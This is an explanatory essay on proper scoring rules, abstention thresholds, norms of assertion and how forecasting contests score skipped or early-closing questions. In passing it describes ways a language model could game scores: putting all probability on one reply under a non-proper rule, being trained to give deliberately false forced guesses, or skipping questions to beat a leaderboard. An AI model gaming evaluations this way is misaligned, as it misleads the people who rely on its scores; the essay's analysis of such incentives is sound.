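A respondent can't raise their expected score by misreporting p. If p is 0.7 and they report 0.9, the scorer also submits the answer at the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.85, where the expected scores are −0.05 and −0.15. If they report 0.5, they miss out on expected scores of 0.15 at the threshold of 0.55 and 0.05 at the threshold of 0.65. Either misreport lowers the expected total by 0.2. Reporting 0.66 or 0.74 doesn't change the total, because the scorer submits the same answers as it would for 0.7.

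Using every threshold between 0 and 1 closes these gaps. The sum becomes an integral:

∫₀^q (y − t) dt = qy − q²/2 = ½[y − (y − q)²].

The last step works because y is 0 or 1, so y² = y. A respondent who answers at every threshold below q therefore gets half a point if correct, minus half the Brier score in either case.

The scorer can also make some thresholds count more than others by giving each a weight w(t), which can't be negative. The score is then

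∫₀^q (y − t) w(t) dt.

Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that rules of this kind are proper, and strictly proper if the weight is positive almost everywhere. Levinstein adds that, with some generalisation, the method yields every proper rule except a few uninteresting ones. So a proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of answer-or-abstain tests, and a single test is the special case in which one threshold has all the weight.

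The theorem is usually stated in terms of losses. If the claim is true, the respondent loses the points they missed by staying silent at thresholds above q. If it is false, they lose the penalties they incurred at thresholds below q:

- true: ∫_q^1 (1 − t) w(t) dt
- false: ∫₀^q t w(t) dt

A constant weight of 1 gives (1 − q)²/2 and q²/2, half the Brier score. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule* (2013), leave out the half, which makes no difference to any ranking. For the logarithmic score the weight is 1/(t(1 − t)). If the claim is true, the factor 1 − t cancels and the loss is

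∫_q^1 (1/t) dt = −ln q.

If it is false, the factor t cancels and the loss is

∫₀^q 1/(1 − t) dt = −ln(1 − q).

A single threshold can also give the Brier score on average, if the scorer picks it at random after the respondent reports q. Levinstein describes a bet that pays $2 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. Someone who buys the bet whenever the price is below 2q makes an average profit of y − (y − q)² dollars. Since they don't know the price in advance, they do best to report their true probability.

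### When the respondent also picks the answer

Unlike the Brier score alone, the integral includes a point for being correct. This makes no difference for a rain forecast because the forecaster can't make it rain, so the extra point is the same whatever they report. Levinstein assumes that people's actions don't affect whether the claims in question are true.

That assumption fails when a respondent picks the answer and then reports how likely it is to be correct. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra, gives Sydney a 15% chance, and knows that it isn't Paris. Here is how three honest replies compare.

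| Reply | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) | Expected y − (y − q)² (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra, 80% | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Sydney, 15% | 0.1275 | 0.0225 |
| Paris, 0% | 0 | 0 |

The Brier score can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. If Paris is the wrong answer, "Paris, 0%" gets a perfect score because it accurately forecasts that the answer will be wrong. If a correct answer earns an extra point, an honest reply earns p² on average, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. The respondent should therefore choose the most likely answer and report its true probability.

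One point is also the smallest bonus that always works. With a bonus of b, an honest reply earns bp − p(1 − p) on average. If b is 0.5, any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right has a negative expected score, and the respondent would do better to answer Paris. The size of the bonus matters for the same reason when developers train language models with rewards that combine correctness and the Brier score.

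With the logarithmic score, no bonus for a correct answer is large enough to remove the problem. If the bonus is 4 points, a respondent who is 1% sure of an answer can expect to gain 0.04 from the bonus and lose 0.056 from the logarithmic score, so "Paris, 0%" still has the higher expected score. A larger bonus only moves the problem to smaller probabilities, because the logarithmic weight in the integral is so large at thresholds near 0 that the points for a correct answer add up to infinity.

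This may not matter much on a four-option multiple-choice test, because the most likely option always has a probability of at least 25%, so a bonus of 4 is enough. The Brier score is safer for open questions, where a respondent may have very little idea of the answer.

Under a Brier score with the extra point, a respondent never gains by abstaining if a blank earns 0, as "Paris, 0%" does. An honest answer has an expected score of p², which is never negative. Someone who can write "Sydney, 15%" doesn't need "I don't know", since readers can decide for themselves whether 15% is good enough. Abstention is useful when there is no room for a number, or when readers are likely to ignore the number.

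### Where the thresholds come from

The theorem allows any weights, so the scorer has to choose them on other grounds. Levinstein bases them on the decisions that a probability will be used to make. For example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her payoff for taking it is −1 if it rains and −2 if it doesn't, and her payoff for leaving it at home is −4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Compared with leaving it, taking it gains her 3 if it rains and loses her 2 if it doesn't. If leaving it counts as 0, these are the entries of the earlier table, 1 − t, 0 and −t, with t = 0.4 and every entry multiplied by 5. She should take the umbrella if her credence in rain is above 0.4, and the 5 measures how much is at stake.

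Philosophers' threshold for belief, W/(R + W), has the same form, but R and W measure how much a person cares about truth and error, while Alice's numbers measure how much she minds getting wet and carrying an umbrella.

Alice may not know which decisions her credence will guide. In Levinstein's account, the weight on a threshold is the probability that she will face a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the expected stakes. Suppose she is equally likely to face a decision with threshold 1/2 and stakes 1 or one with threshold 2/3 and stakes 15. Being on the right side of 2/3 then counts 15 times as much as being on the right side of 1/2.

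The Brier score suits someone who gives every threshold equal weight. The logarithmic score gives a threshold of 0.99 about 25 times as much weight as one of 0.5, which suits high-stakes decisions about very likely or very unlikely events. In Levinstein's example, a homeowner who puts the chance of a house fire at 1 in 100 will pay far more for insurance than one who puts it at 1 in 10,000. But nobody acts differently on a chance of 1 in a million than on a chance of 1 in 10 million, so the logarithmic score isn't a perfect fit even here. Most decisions about rain depend on whether its probability is above or below about a half. For these, Levinstein recommends the spherical score, a proper rule that gives a threshold of 0.5 nearly three times as much weight as a threshold of 0 or 1.

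Some philosophers think that accuracy alone can settle the choice of scoring rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of conditions on measures of inaccuracy, one by Leitgeb and Pettigrew and the other by D'Agostino and Sinigaglia, that each single out the Brier score. Levinstein doubts that any intuitive idea of accuracy makes one rule correct for everybody, but doesn't rule out a purely epistemic justification for proper rules. The practical account seems more useful for testing a medical chatbot, because a measure of pure accuracy leaves out what happens to a patient who acts on a wrong answer.

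The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks first. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people's forecasts on the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. They used a family of rules with the weight t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1), which includes the Brier score (α = β = 1) and the logarithmic score (α = β = 0). As α and β grow in a fixed ratio, the weight concentrates around the threshold α/(α + β), and the rule becomes more like a single answer-or-abstain test. With α = 30 and β = 90, which put the threshold at 0.25, constant forecasts of 0.5 and 0.85 get practically the same score.

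| Forecaster | Brier rank | Logarithmic rank | Rank with α = 9, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Forecaster 1 came third by the Brier score and last by the logarithmic score, because they made extreme forecasts and some of those were wrong. The two rules' rankings of all ten forecasters had a correlation of only 0.15, so the choice of rule can matter, although earlier researchers had often reported that it makes little difference. Ten forecasters are too few to show how often it matters. By the theorem, if one forecaster does at least as well as another at every threshold, every proper rule ranks the first at least as high as the second. The weights can determine which of two forecasters ranks higher only when each does better at some thresholds.

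Douven and Marjieh (2026), in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*, used a large dataset of probability judgements to test which scoring rule best predicts how often people make correct yes-or-no judgements when they judge by a given threshold. The spherical score predicted best at lower thresholds and a rule called Power 3 at higher ones, while the Brier and logarithmic scores were rarely the best. Much of the rules' predictive power came from rewarding calibration and sharpness (forecasts close to 0 or 1), although the spherical and Brier scores also had some predictive power beyond that.

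These results are most relevant to a scorer who needs one number to cover several possible uses. A scorer who knows the threshold is 0.9 can score the answers and abstentions at 0.9. If she knows only that it lies between 0.8 and 0.95, she can spread the weight over that range and put none elsewhere. The rule would still be proper, but it wouldn't distinguish a report of 0.3 from one of 0.7, which may not matter to her.

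Researchers often fix the threshold even when they don't know the right one. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) finds that researchers at three conferences on machine learning, algorithmic fairness and health strongly prefer metrics that use a fixed threshold or count only the top-ranked cases. The paper promotes wider use of the Brier score and provides software to calculate it. The Brier score makes sense for a classifier that will be used by hospitals that weigh errors differently, but a single score doesn't show how the classifier performs at each hospital's threshold.

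### A score that isn't proper

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score for language models that uses the probability they give to every possible reply, including "I don't know". With the default settings, the Distributional Correctness Score is

(C − W)(1 − K),

where C is the probability on the correct answer, W the total on wrong answers and K the probability on "I don't know". It runs from −1 to 1, and a model that puts everything on "I don't know" gets 0.

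Burns compares two models that both assign 40% probability to the correct answer. One puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The other puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know", and scores 0.12. The ordinary score table already captures this difference, which accuracy alone would miss. If each model picks its reply at random with these probabilities, its expected score at L = 1 is C − W, which is −0.19 for the first and 0.19 for the second. The extra factor 1 − K in Burns's score only brings the scores closer to zero.

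The score isn't proper, because a model can get a higher expected score by misreporting its beliefs than by reporting them honestly. Suppose it believes that one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and that two others have 20% each. If it reports these probabilities, with nothing on "I don't know", it scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 when the first answer is correct and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 when one of the others is. Its expected score is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.12. It would do better by putting 100% on the first answer, which has an expected score of 0.2, or 100% on "I don't know", which scores 0.

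More generally, a model does best by putting nothing on its less likely answers. If it puts K on "I don't know" and the rest on a favourite with probability p, its expected score is (2p − 1)(1 − K)², which is highest at K = 0 when p is above 1/2 and at K = 1 when p is below 1/2. A model that maximised its expected score would therefore always put everything on one reply, and the scorer would learn only whether p exceeded 1/2, as in the simple table with L = 1. Burns also derives a threshold of 1/2 for guessing, but the example shows that a model that reports its beliefs honestly can expect to lose points even at 60%.

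Burns says that the score is "intentionally not a proper scoring rule", arguing that test questions, unlike weather forecasts, have fixed answers, so it is meaningless to ask a model how often each option is correct. The score is meant to reward trustworthy behaviour instead. But proper scoring rules also work for questions with fixed answers, because a probability can express the respondent's uncertainty. A stranger's birthday is a fixed date, for example, but 1 in 365 is still a sensible probability for a guess at it. A user needs to know how uncertain the respondent is when deciding whether to rely on an answer.

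Burns tested six fairly small models on 12 existing tests, and on half of the tests every model had a negative average score. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 0.678. Much of the gap between accuracy and score comes from the scale, since a model that put 100% on its favourite answers and got 67.8% of them right would score only 0.36. The remaining difference reflects how Llama spreads its probability across the options. A model trained to maximise the score would learn to put all its probability on one option.

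## What does one outcome show about an answer or an abstention?

A student who has never studied chemistry picks C at random on a four-option chemistry question. C is correct, so the student earns 1 point, the same as a classmate who knew the answer.

One right or wrong answer is some evidence about whether a student was guessing. Suppose half of a class studied and get 90% of their answers right, while the other half guess and get 25% right. A correct answer then raises the probability that a given student studied from 50% to 78%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 12%.

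One outcome is much weaker evidence about whether someone should have answered. At a threshold of t = 0.75, a respondent whose probability of being correct, p, is 0.8 should answer, and one with p = 0.7 should abstain. If both kinds of respondent are equally common and both answer anyway, a correct answer raises the probability that the respondent should have answered from 50% to only 53%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 40%.

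### Truth and knowledge as norms of assertion

Did the lucky student do anything wrong by answering? Philosophers discuss this as a question about the norms of assertion, the rules for when a person may claim something is true.

According to the truth norm, people should assert only what is true. Weiner (2005) defends this norm in *Must we know what we say?* and argues that asserting something without knowing it can be entirely proper. According to the knowledge norm, people should assert only what they know. Its best-known defender is Williamson (1996), who looked in *Knowing and asserting* for rules that make assertion what it is, much as the rules of chess make chess what it is.

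The knowledge norm explains several habits of conversation. Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, points out that people use "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" interchangeably, and that someone who can't answer says "I don't know". If someone does answer, it is usually fair to ask how they know, even though they never said they did. It also sounds absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't know that it is", even though both halves could be true.

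Lotteries also seem to favour the knowledge norm. *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996) describes a lottery with 20 million tickets and one winner. It seems fine to tell a ticket holder "It's probably a loser", but not "It's a loser". The knowledge norm explains the difference if nobody can know from the odds alone that a ticket will lose. The truth norm doesn't, since the ticket almost certainly will lose. Weiner argues that "It's a loser" sounds wrong because it suggests the speaker has inside information. Whiting objects in *Stick to the Facts* that speakers can normally cancel such a suggestion, yet the statement sounds no better if the speaker adds that they have no inside information.

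Predictions are harder to reconcile with the knowledge norm. In Weiner's example, Captain Jack Aubrey has spent the day watching French warships and tells his lieutenant, "The French will wait until nightfall to attack." He hasn't seen their orders, so he doesn't know this, but he has long experience of fighting the French and seems entitled to say it.

Benton (2012), in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions*, replies that the lieutenant can still ask how Aubrey knows. In Weiner's version of the conversation, Aubrey then admits that he doesn't know and calls his claim a prediction. Benton sees this as a retreat to a weaker claim, and the retreat makes sense only if the unqualified claim required knowledge. He thinks people let the original remark pass because a captain in battle has to say something.

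This explains the retreat well, but it implies that many sensible statements about the future break a rule, even though nobody objects to them. A scorer can avoid the dispute by announcing what an answer will count as. If the instructions tell respondents to answer when they are more than 75% sure, readers can take an answer to mean "I think it's C", which isn't a claim to know.

### Which norm can a scorer enforce?

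A scorer who learns only whether an answer was correct can enforce the truth norm but not the knowledge norm.

| Answer | Truth norm | Knowledge norm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the respondent knew it | Followed | Followed | 1 |
| Right by luck | Followed | Broken | 1 |
| Wrong, despite good evidence | Broken | Broken | −L |

Every wrong answer breaks both norms, because nobody can know something false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* reports that some defenders of the knowledge norm excuse a speaker who reasonably thought they knew. A wrong answer scores −L whether or not the speaker is excused.

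A right answer may not show knowledge, even when it isn't a guess. In an example of Whiting's, Pip sees what looks like chocolate in the cupboard and so believes that there is chocolate there. He actually saw play food, but there is real chocolate hidden at the back. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but he doesn't seem to know that there is chocolate in the cupboard. If someone asks him whether there is, he still earns a full point for answering "yes".

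Raising the penalty doesn't help. In the lottery with 20 million tickets, "It's a loser" has a positive expected score at any penalty below 19,999,999. A higher penalty would also discourage people who had read yesterday's football result in a newspaper from answering. They normally count as knowing the result, though newspapers surely misprint scores more often than once in 20 million. So no threshold separates what people know from what is merely very probable.

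Whiting accepts the truth norm but distinguishes between whether a warrant for an assertion exists and whether the speaker has it. If a guess is true, its truth warrants it, but the guesser doesn't have that warrant because having it requires knowledge. An answer key can show that the warrant existed, but finding out whether the respondent had it requires looking at their evidence.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, other philosophers treat truth as the aim of assertion instead of a condition for being allowed to assert. On this view, a false assertion is like a footballer's missed shot, which fails to score but breaks no rule. This view seems the best way to understand points awarded after the fact. A score of −L records that the answer was wrong, and the prospect of losing L points gives the respondent a reason to consider the evidence before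 answering.

### Can an abstention be wrong in hindsight?

Leaving a question blank breaks neither norm, since both restrict only what people assert. Saying "I don't know" does assert something about the speaker, and it is false if the speaker did know. But learning that the correct answer was 1912 doesn't show whether the speaker knew it.

An abstention can still be a missed opportunity. In the ten-question example, respondent B left five questions blank. This avoided a loss of 5L points if B's best guesses were all wrong, but missed a gain of 5 points if they were all right. B scores 0 on these questions in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the scorer needs the withheld answers, meaning the answers B would have given if forced.

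Suppose that an abstention earns a points if the withheld answer was wrong and loses b points if it was right. As before, a right answer earns R and a wrong one loses W. The expected scores are

- answering: pR − (1 − p)W
- abstaining: (1 − p)a − pb

Answering is better when p(R + b) > (1 − p)(W + a), which gives a new threshold:

p > (W + a)/(R + W + a + b).

With R = 1 and W = 3, the threshold without hindsight credit is 0.75. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 raises it to 0.80, and setting a = 0 and b = 1 lowers it to 0.60. Setting a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 leaves it at 0.75, as does any a and b in the same ratio as W and R. Hindsight credit affects the respondent's decision only by moving the threshold, and the scorer could instead change W to 4 to get 0.80 or to 1.5 to get 0.60.

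Hindsight credit doesn't remove luck either. At a threshold of 0.75, a respondent with p = 0.7 should abstain, but their withheld answer will be right seven times out of ten. Most of their good decisions to abstain will therefore look like mistakes.

### Who supplies the withheld answer?

The simplest way to get a withheld answer is to ask abstaining respondents for their best guess, but this gives them an incentive to write down a wrong one. Someone who is 80% sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra can abstain, write down "Paris" and receive a score of *a* for certain.

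Respondents who see this will compare the expected score of answering with a, and will answer only if

p > (W + a)/(R + W).

The deduction b has dropped out because it never applies to respondents who deliberately write down a false guess. With R = 1, W = 0, a = 1 and b = 0, the threshold is 1/2 for honest respondents and 1 for dishonest ones, since an answer earns p on average and an abstention with a false guess earns 1. A dishonest respondent therefore does better to abstain whenever they are uncertain, even if they are 99% sure of the answer.

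The loophole is narrower for yes-or-no questions, because an uncertain respondent has no guess that is sure to be wrong. With the same values, someone who is 80% sure of "yes" scores 0.8 on average by abstaining and writing down "no", the same as by answering "yes". If b is above 0, answering scores higher on average.

A scorer can also close the loophole by rewarding correct guesses. Suppose a separate round forces everyone to answer every question, with c points for each correct answer. A respondent who abstains in the main round expects p(c − b) + (1 − p)a from an honest forced answer and a from a deliberately false one. The honest answer has the higher expected score if c is greater than a + b. The extra points don't affect the decision to abstain, because an honest respondent expects the same number whether they answer or abstain in the main round.

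The scorer can ask a language model the same question in two separate conversations and forbid abstaining in one of them. Moon does this, and treats the reply to the "never abstain" prompt as the answer that the model withholds when it abstains under another prompt. The model can't coordinate its replies across the two conversations, but training could still teach it to give false guesses.

A bigger problem is that changing the prompt can change the answer. A model might write "Lyon" when forced to answer, but "Marseille" if it chose to answer under the other prompt. Moon calls this answer drift, and checks for its effects by repeating some comparisons using only the answers that stayed the same.

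One of those comparisons concerns which questions the models declined. Moon counted the right answers that each of 12 versions of small open models withheld. He then counted how many each would have withheld if it had declined the same number of questions, but the ones where it was least confident in its forced answer. On average, the models' own choices withheld about 7 more right answers per hundred abstentions than this rule would have. They withheld about 6 fewer than a rule based on the models' predictions of whether they would know the answer, though that difference could be due to chance. Both comparisons were sensitive to answer drift and to the grader, so they are weak evidence about how well the models choose which questions to decline.

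### From one answer to many

Luck matters less over a long series of questions. When an abstention earns t, a respondent's average gain over always abstaining is again coverage × (accuracy − t), where accuracy counts only the questions they answered.

Very different respondents can have the same gain. At t = 0.75, a respondent who answers 20% of the questions with 0.95 accuracy gains 0.04, and so does one who answers 80% with 0.80 accuracy. The formula leaves out the withheld answers, so it can't show whether either respondent should have answered more questions.

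A risk-coverage curve is a tool from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. To draw the curve, the scorer needs an answer to every question and the respondent's confidence in each answer. The scorer starts with the most confident answers and adds the rest in order of decreasing confidence. At each step, the curve shows coverage, the share of questions whose answers are included so far, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

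The earlier respondent has 100 questions, with a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 80% on 30 and 60% on the other 30. The table shows the expected risk and the gain over always abstaining at three thresholds.

| Answers included | Coverage | Risk | Gain at t = 0.5 | Gain at t = 0.75 | Gain at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 40% | 5% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Top 70 | 70% | 11% | 0.27 | 0.095 | −0.01 |
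| All 100 | 100% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

The respondent should give all 100 answers at t = 0.5, 70 at t = 0.75 and 40 at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75, the 30 answers after the first 40 are worth giving because they are right 80% of the time, even though they lower accuracy from 95% to 89%. If only accuracy counted, the respondent should stop at 40 whatever the value of t.

The curve depends on how well the respondent ranks their good answers above their bad ones, not on the exact probabilities they state. If this respondent halved all their stated probabilities, the answers would stay in the same order, so the curve would not change. But a respondent who believed the halved probabilities would answer nothing at t = 0.5 and lose the whole gain of 0.30.

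The curve also allows a fairer comparison between respondents who answer different numbers of questions. A answered ten questions and got six right, while B answered five and got four right. If A's five most confident answers were all right, A did better than B at the same coverage, and A's overall accuracy is lower only because A answered five more questions.

### How many answers are enough?

B's accuracy of 0.80 is above a threshold of 0.75, but it comes from only five answers. With one more error it would have been 0.60.

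The standard error measures how far an observed accuracy typically falls from the respondent's long-run accuracy. If the answers are independent and each has the same chance of being right, the standard error for an accuracy of 0.80 over n answers is

√(0.8 × 0.2/n) = 0.4/√n.

A common standard for ruling out luck is a gap of at least two standard errors. For 0.80 to be that far above 0.75, two standard errors, or 0.8/√n, can be at most 0.05, so n must be at least 256. Only answered questions count towards n, so a respondent who answers half the questions needs a test with about 512.

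Even with 256 answers, a respondent whose long-run accuracy is 0.80 has only about an even chance of meeting this standard, because their observed accuracy will be below 0.80 about half the time. With 576 answers, the chance rises to about 84%. Smaller margins need more answers, such as about 763 for an observed accuracy of 0.78 to be two standard errors above 0.75. Related questions add less information than independent ones, since a forecaster who misjudges an election may get ten questions about it wrong.

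Meeting the standard shows only that answering was better overall than always abstaining. The respondent in the table would meet it at t = 0.75 by answering every question on a long enough test, since 80% of the answers would be right. But 30% of the answers would each have only a 60% chance of being right, so the respondent should withhold them.

### Do scoring rules rank the same forecasts alike?

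After one question, any positive penalty puts a right answer above a blank and a blank above a wrong answer. Rules for scoring probabilities don't always agree with one another in this way. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, compares three strictly proper rules. Let r be the probability that a forecaster gave to the correct option, and S the sum of the squares of all the probabilities they gave. Higher scores are better under each rule:

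- quadratic: 2r − S
- spherical: r/√S
- logarithmic: ln r

The quadratic rule is the Brier score on a different scale. On a single question with two possible outcomes, all three rules rank forecasters in the same order, by the probability they gave to the correct outcome. With more than two outcomes, the rankings can differ. Suppose Carl and Dina answer a four-option question, and the first option is correct.

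| | Probabilities given | Quadratic | Spherical | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | −0.69 |
| Dina | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.76 | −0.92 |

Carl gave the correct option a higher probability, but Dina scores better under the quadratic and spherical rules because Carl also put 0.5 on a single wrong option. When there are more than two options, the logarithmic rule is the only proper rule whose score does not depend on how a forecaster divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

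Bickel tested how much this matters with five years of midterm exams from a decision analysis course at Stanford, taken by 1,030 students. Each exam had 15 four-option questions, and students gave a probability for every option. The course used the logarithmic rule, and Bickel rescored the exams with the other two. The three rules ranked students almost identically by total score, with correlations between 0.991 and 0.997. On individual questions, the correlations ranged from 0.906 to 1.

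On one question, a tenth of the students would still have dropped at least 21% in rank if the scoring had switched from the logarithmic to the quadratic rule. On one question, nearly a third of the class could have complained that they scored lower than someone who gave the correct option a smaller probability. In an earlier weather-forecasting experiment with 30 people, one forecaster would have ranked 15 places higher under the spherical rule than under the logarithmic one.

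Bickel recommends the logarithmic rule when rankings matter, as in exams. Students who compare papers would find it hard to accept that Dina beat Carl. But someone who has to act on the forecasts may care that Carl thought a wrong option just as likely as the right one, and could reasonably prefer a rule that takes this into account.

Two scoring rules can rank forecasters in the same order on every question and still rank them differently overall. This happened when the Brier and logarithmic scores were applied to Merkle and Steyvers's ten forecasters on yes-or-no questions. The overall rankings were very different because the two rules weight one bad miss differently relative to several small ones.

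## How do forecasting contests treat skipped, late and void questions?

Merkle and Steyvers's ten forecasters all answered the same 21 questions, but in public forecasting contests people choose which questions to answer and report a probability for each. Skipping a question is a form of abstention. The organisers have to decide how to score it, what to do while an outcome is unknown, and what to do if the outcome never becomes clear.

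### Why averages reward skipping

The simplest ranking averages each person's Brier scores, (y − q)², over the questions they answered. Suppose a forecaster has an average of 0.10 and is 60% sure that a bill will pass. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster can expect a better average by skipping the question, even if 60% is exactly right.

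Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, work out which questions a forecaster should skip. An honest forecast of p has an expected score of p(1 − p), so someone with an average of 0.10 should skip every question they would put between about 11% and 89%. Between about 32% and 68%, an honest forecast makes that average worse whatever the outcome. For example, a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 even if the event happens.

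Skipping a question can also lower the average, which makes the next question look worse by comparison. The earlier respondent has 100 questions, 40 at a probability of 0.95, 30 at 0.8 and 30 at 0.6. Answering all of them gives an expected average of 0.139. Dropping the 30 hardest lowers it to 0.096, and dropping the next 30 lowers it to 0.048. If every question had a different probability, the respondent would get the best expected average by answering only the one they were surest of.

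Whether skipping a question helps a forecaster's average also depends on their record. A forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16, so answering would probably improve an average of 0.20 and worsen an average of 0.10. Better forecasters therefore have more reason to skip hard questions, which are often where the organisers most want their help.

### Scoring against the crowd

Scoring forecasters relative to one another removes this incentive, provided the scorer adds up the results. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (last updated in August 2023), subtracts the crowd's median Brier score from each person's own and adds up the differences over all the questions in a challenge. A skipped question adds 0 to the total.

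Let q be the crowd's forecast. Judged by the forecaster's own probability p, the crowd is off by p − q, which adds the square of that gap to its expected Brier score. The expected gain from answering honestly is therefore

(p − q)².

This is never negative, so skipping never helps. If the crowd gives the bill a 50% chance, a forecaster who gives it 60% gains 0.01 on average by answering. GJ Open's published figures are twice as large, because the site adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". If the crowd is also at 60%, answering doesn't change the forecaster's score.

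The forecaster's p may be wrong. Suppose the real chance is 30%, the crowd says 35% and the forecaster says 50%. The forecaster expects to gain 0.0225, but the true expected result is a loss of 0.20² − 0.05² = 0.0375. Answering helps only if the forecast is closer to the real chance than the crowd's is. A forecaster who suspects that the crowd knows better can copy its forecast.

Averaging the relative scores would again discourage good forecasters from answering some questions. Someone who is certain that an event won't happen gains only 0.0025 over a crowd that puts it at 5%, or 0.005 on GJ Open's scale. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters often beat the crowd by more than 0.05 on average, so answering such a question would lower their average even though they know the outcome.

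Copying can earn points. Suppose two forecasters say 40% and 80%, and a third, who knows nothing about the subject, enters their mean of 60%. If the event happens, the copier scores 0.16 and the other two average 0.20, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the copier scores 0.36 and the others average 0.40. A rule that compares people with the average of the others' scores gives the copier an advantage of 0.04 either way. Sempere and Lawsen warn that many copied forecasts make the crowd slower to respond to news, since copiers seldom update.

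### What fills the blank?

Metaculus, another forecasting site, has two main scores, both based on the logarithmic score. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the baseline score gives 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect one. Skipping a yes-or-no question therefore earns the same as saying 50%. A forecaster who honestly reports 60% gets about 26 points if the event happens and loses about 32 if it doesn't, so the expected gain is about 3 points.

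The peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. In tournaments, Metaculus adds up each forecaster's peer scores, counting 0 for skipped questions, and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each positive total, so someone with twice as many points gets four times as much money. Metaculus often hides the crowd's forecast at the start of a tournament question to make copying harder.

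Metaculus also awards medals for peer accuracy, and for these it uses an average. When it tried ranking people by their plain average peer score, very lucky forecasters with fewer than five questions came out on top. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the site now divides the sum of a person's peer scores by their total coverage, treating any total below 30 as 30. Coverage is the share of a question's lifetime during which the person had a forecast in place, so a question answered from start to finish counts as 1.

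Suppose a forecaster has earned 400 points from 20 fully covered questions and expects 5 more from another. Answering it would raise their score from 400/30 = 13.3 to 405/30 = 13.5. If they had 800 points from 40 questions, answering it would lower their score from 800/40 = 20 to 805/41 = 19.6. The minimum divisor of 30 stops a lucky beginner from winning, but a strong forecaster who has passed 30 questions can still gain by skipping questions like this one.

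ForecastBench, a continuing contest for AI forecasters, gives entrants less room to choose questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* invites developers to submit forecasts every two weeks on 500 questions, half from prediction platforms and half from datasets. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the contest's data and code, Dominus (2026) reports that models need 95% coverage to appear on the leaderboard and that missing forecasts are treated as probabilities of 50%.

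If a skipped question is scored as a 50% forecast, answering it has an expected gain of (p − 0.5)², which is the same formula with q = 0.5. Dominus also describes an "Imputed Forecaster" in the data, whose forecast on every resolved market question is the market's price. If skipped questions were scored using that price, skipping would be as good as copying the market, and a model that usually did worse than the market would gain by skipping up to 5% of the questions.

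*Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to scoring incomplete sets of forecasts, describes filtering as an alternative to filling in blanks. Filtering restricts the comparison between forecasters to suitable questions. If the scorer keeps only the questions that everyone answered, one person's skip removes a question from everyone's score. Another method is to adjust each score for the question's estimated difficulty, as ForecastBench now does. The contest first ranked entrants by ordinary Brier scores, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that this ranking doesn't work when entrants answer different questions.

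Abstention therefore has little use in a contest that accepts probabilities and adds up the scores, because someone with no idea can enter 50% or copy the crowd. A person may still skip a question to avoid an evening of research. A program that would have done well can lose many points by skipping. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, mentions a bot that lost about 150 points by missing ten questions.

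### Questions that close early

Forecasters can also abstain for part of a question's lifetime. On GJ Open, a forecast stands until its author changes it. The site averages the daily scores and multiplies the gap between the forecaster's score and the crowd's by the share of possible days the forecast stood, so the gap counts half for someone who joins halfway through. The site doesn't let anyone withdraw a forecast, because people would delete theirs once it became clear that they would score badly.

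This kind of averaging has a flaw when a question can close early. In an example from Sempere and Lawsen, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for the rest of the year. A forecaster reports x for the first two weeks and 0 afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks make up the whole average, and the score is (1 − x)². If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. The expected score is

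0.1(1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52)x²,

which is lowest at x = 0.74. A forecaster who believes 10% should therefore say 74%. Sempere and Lawsen found that GJ Open's crowd started too high on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, as this incentive would predict, though they doubt that anyone did it deliberately.

Metaculus solves the problem by averaging scores until the scheduled closing date, counting the score as 0 after the question resolves. The first two weeks then count as 2/52 of the year whatever happens, so 10% is the best report. But good forecasts can earn few points when a question resolves early. If a 100-day question resolves "yes" after ten days, someone who said 90% throughout gets 85 points for a tenth of the time, or 8.5 in total.

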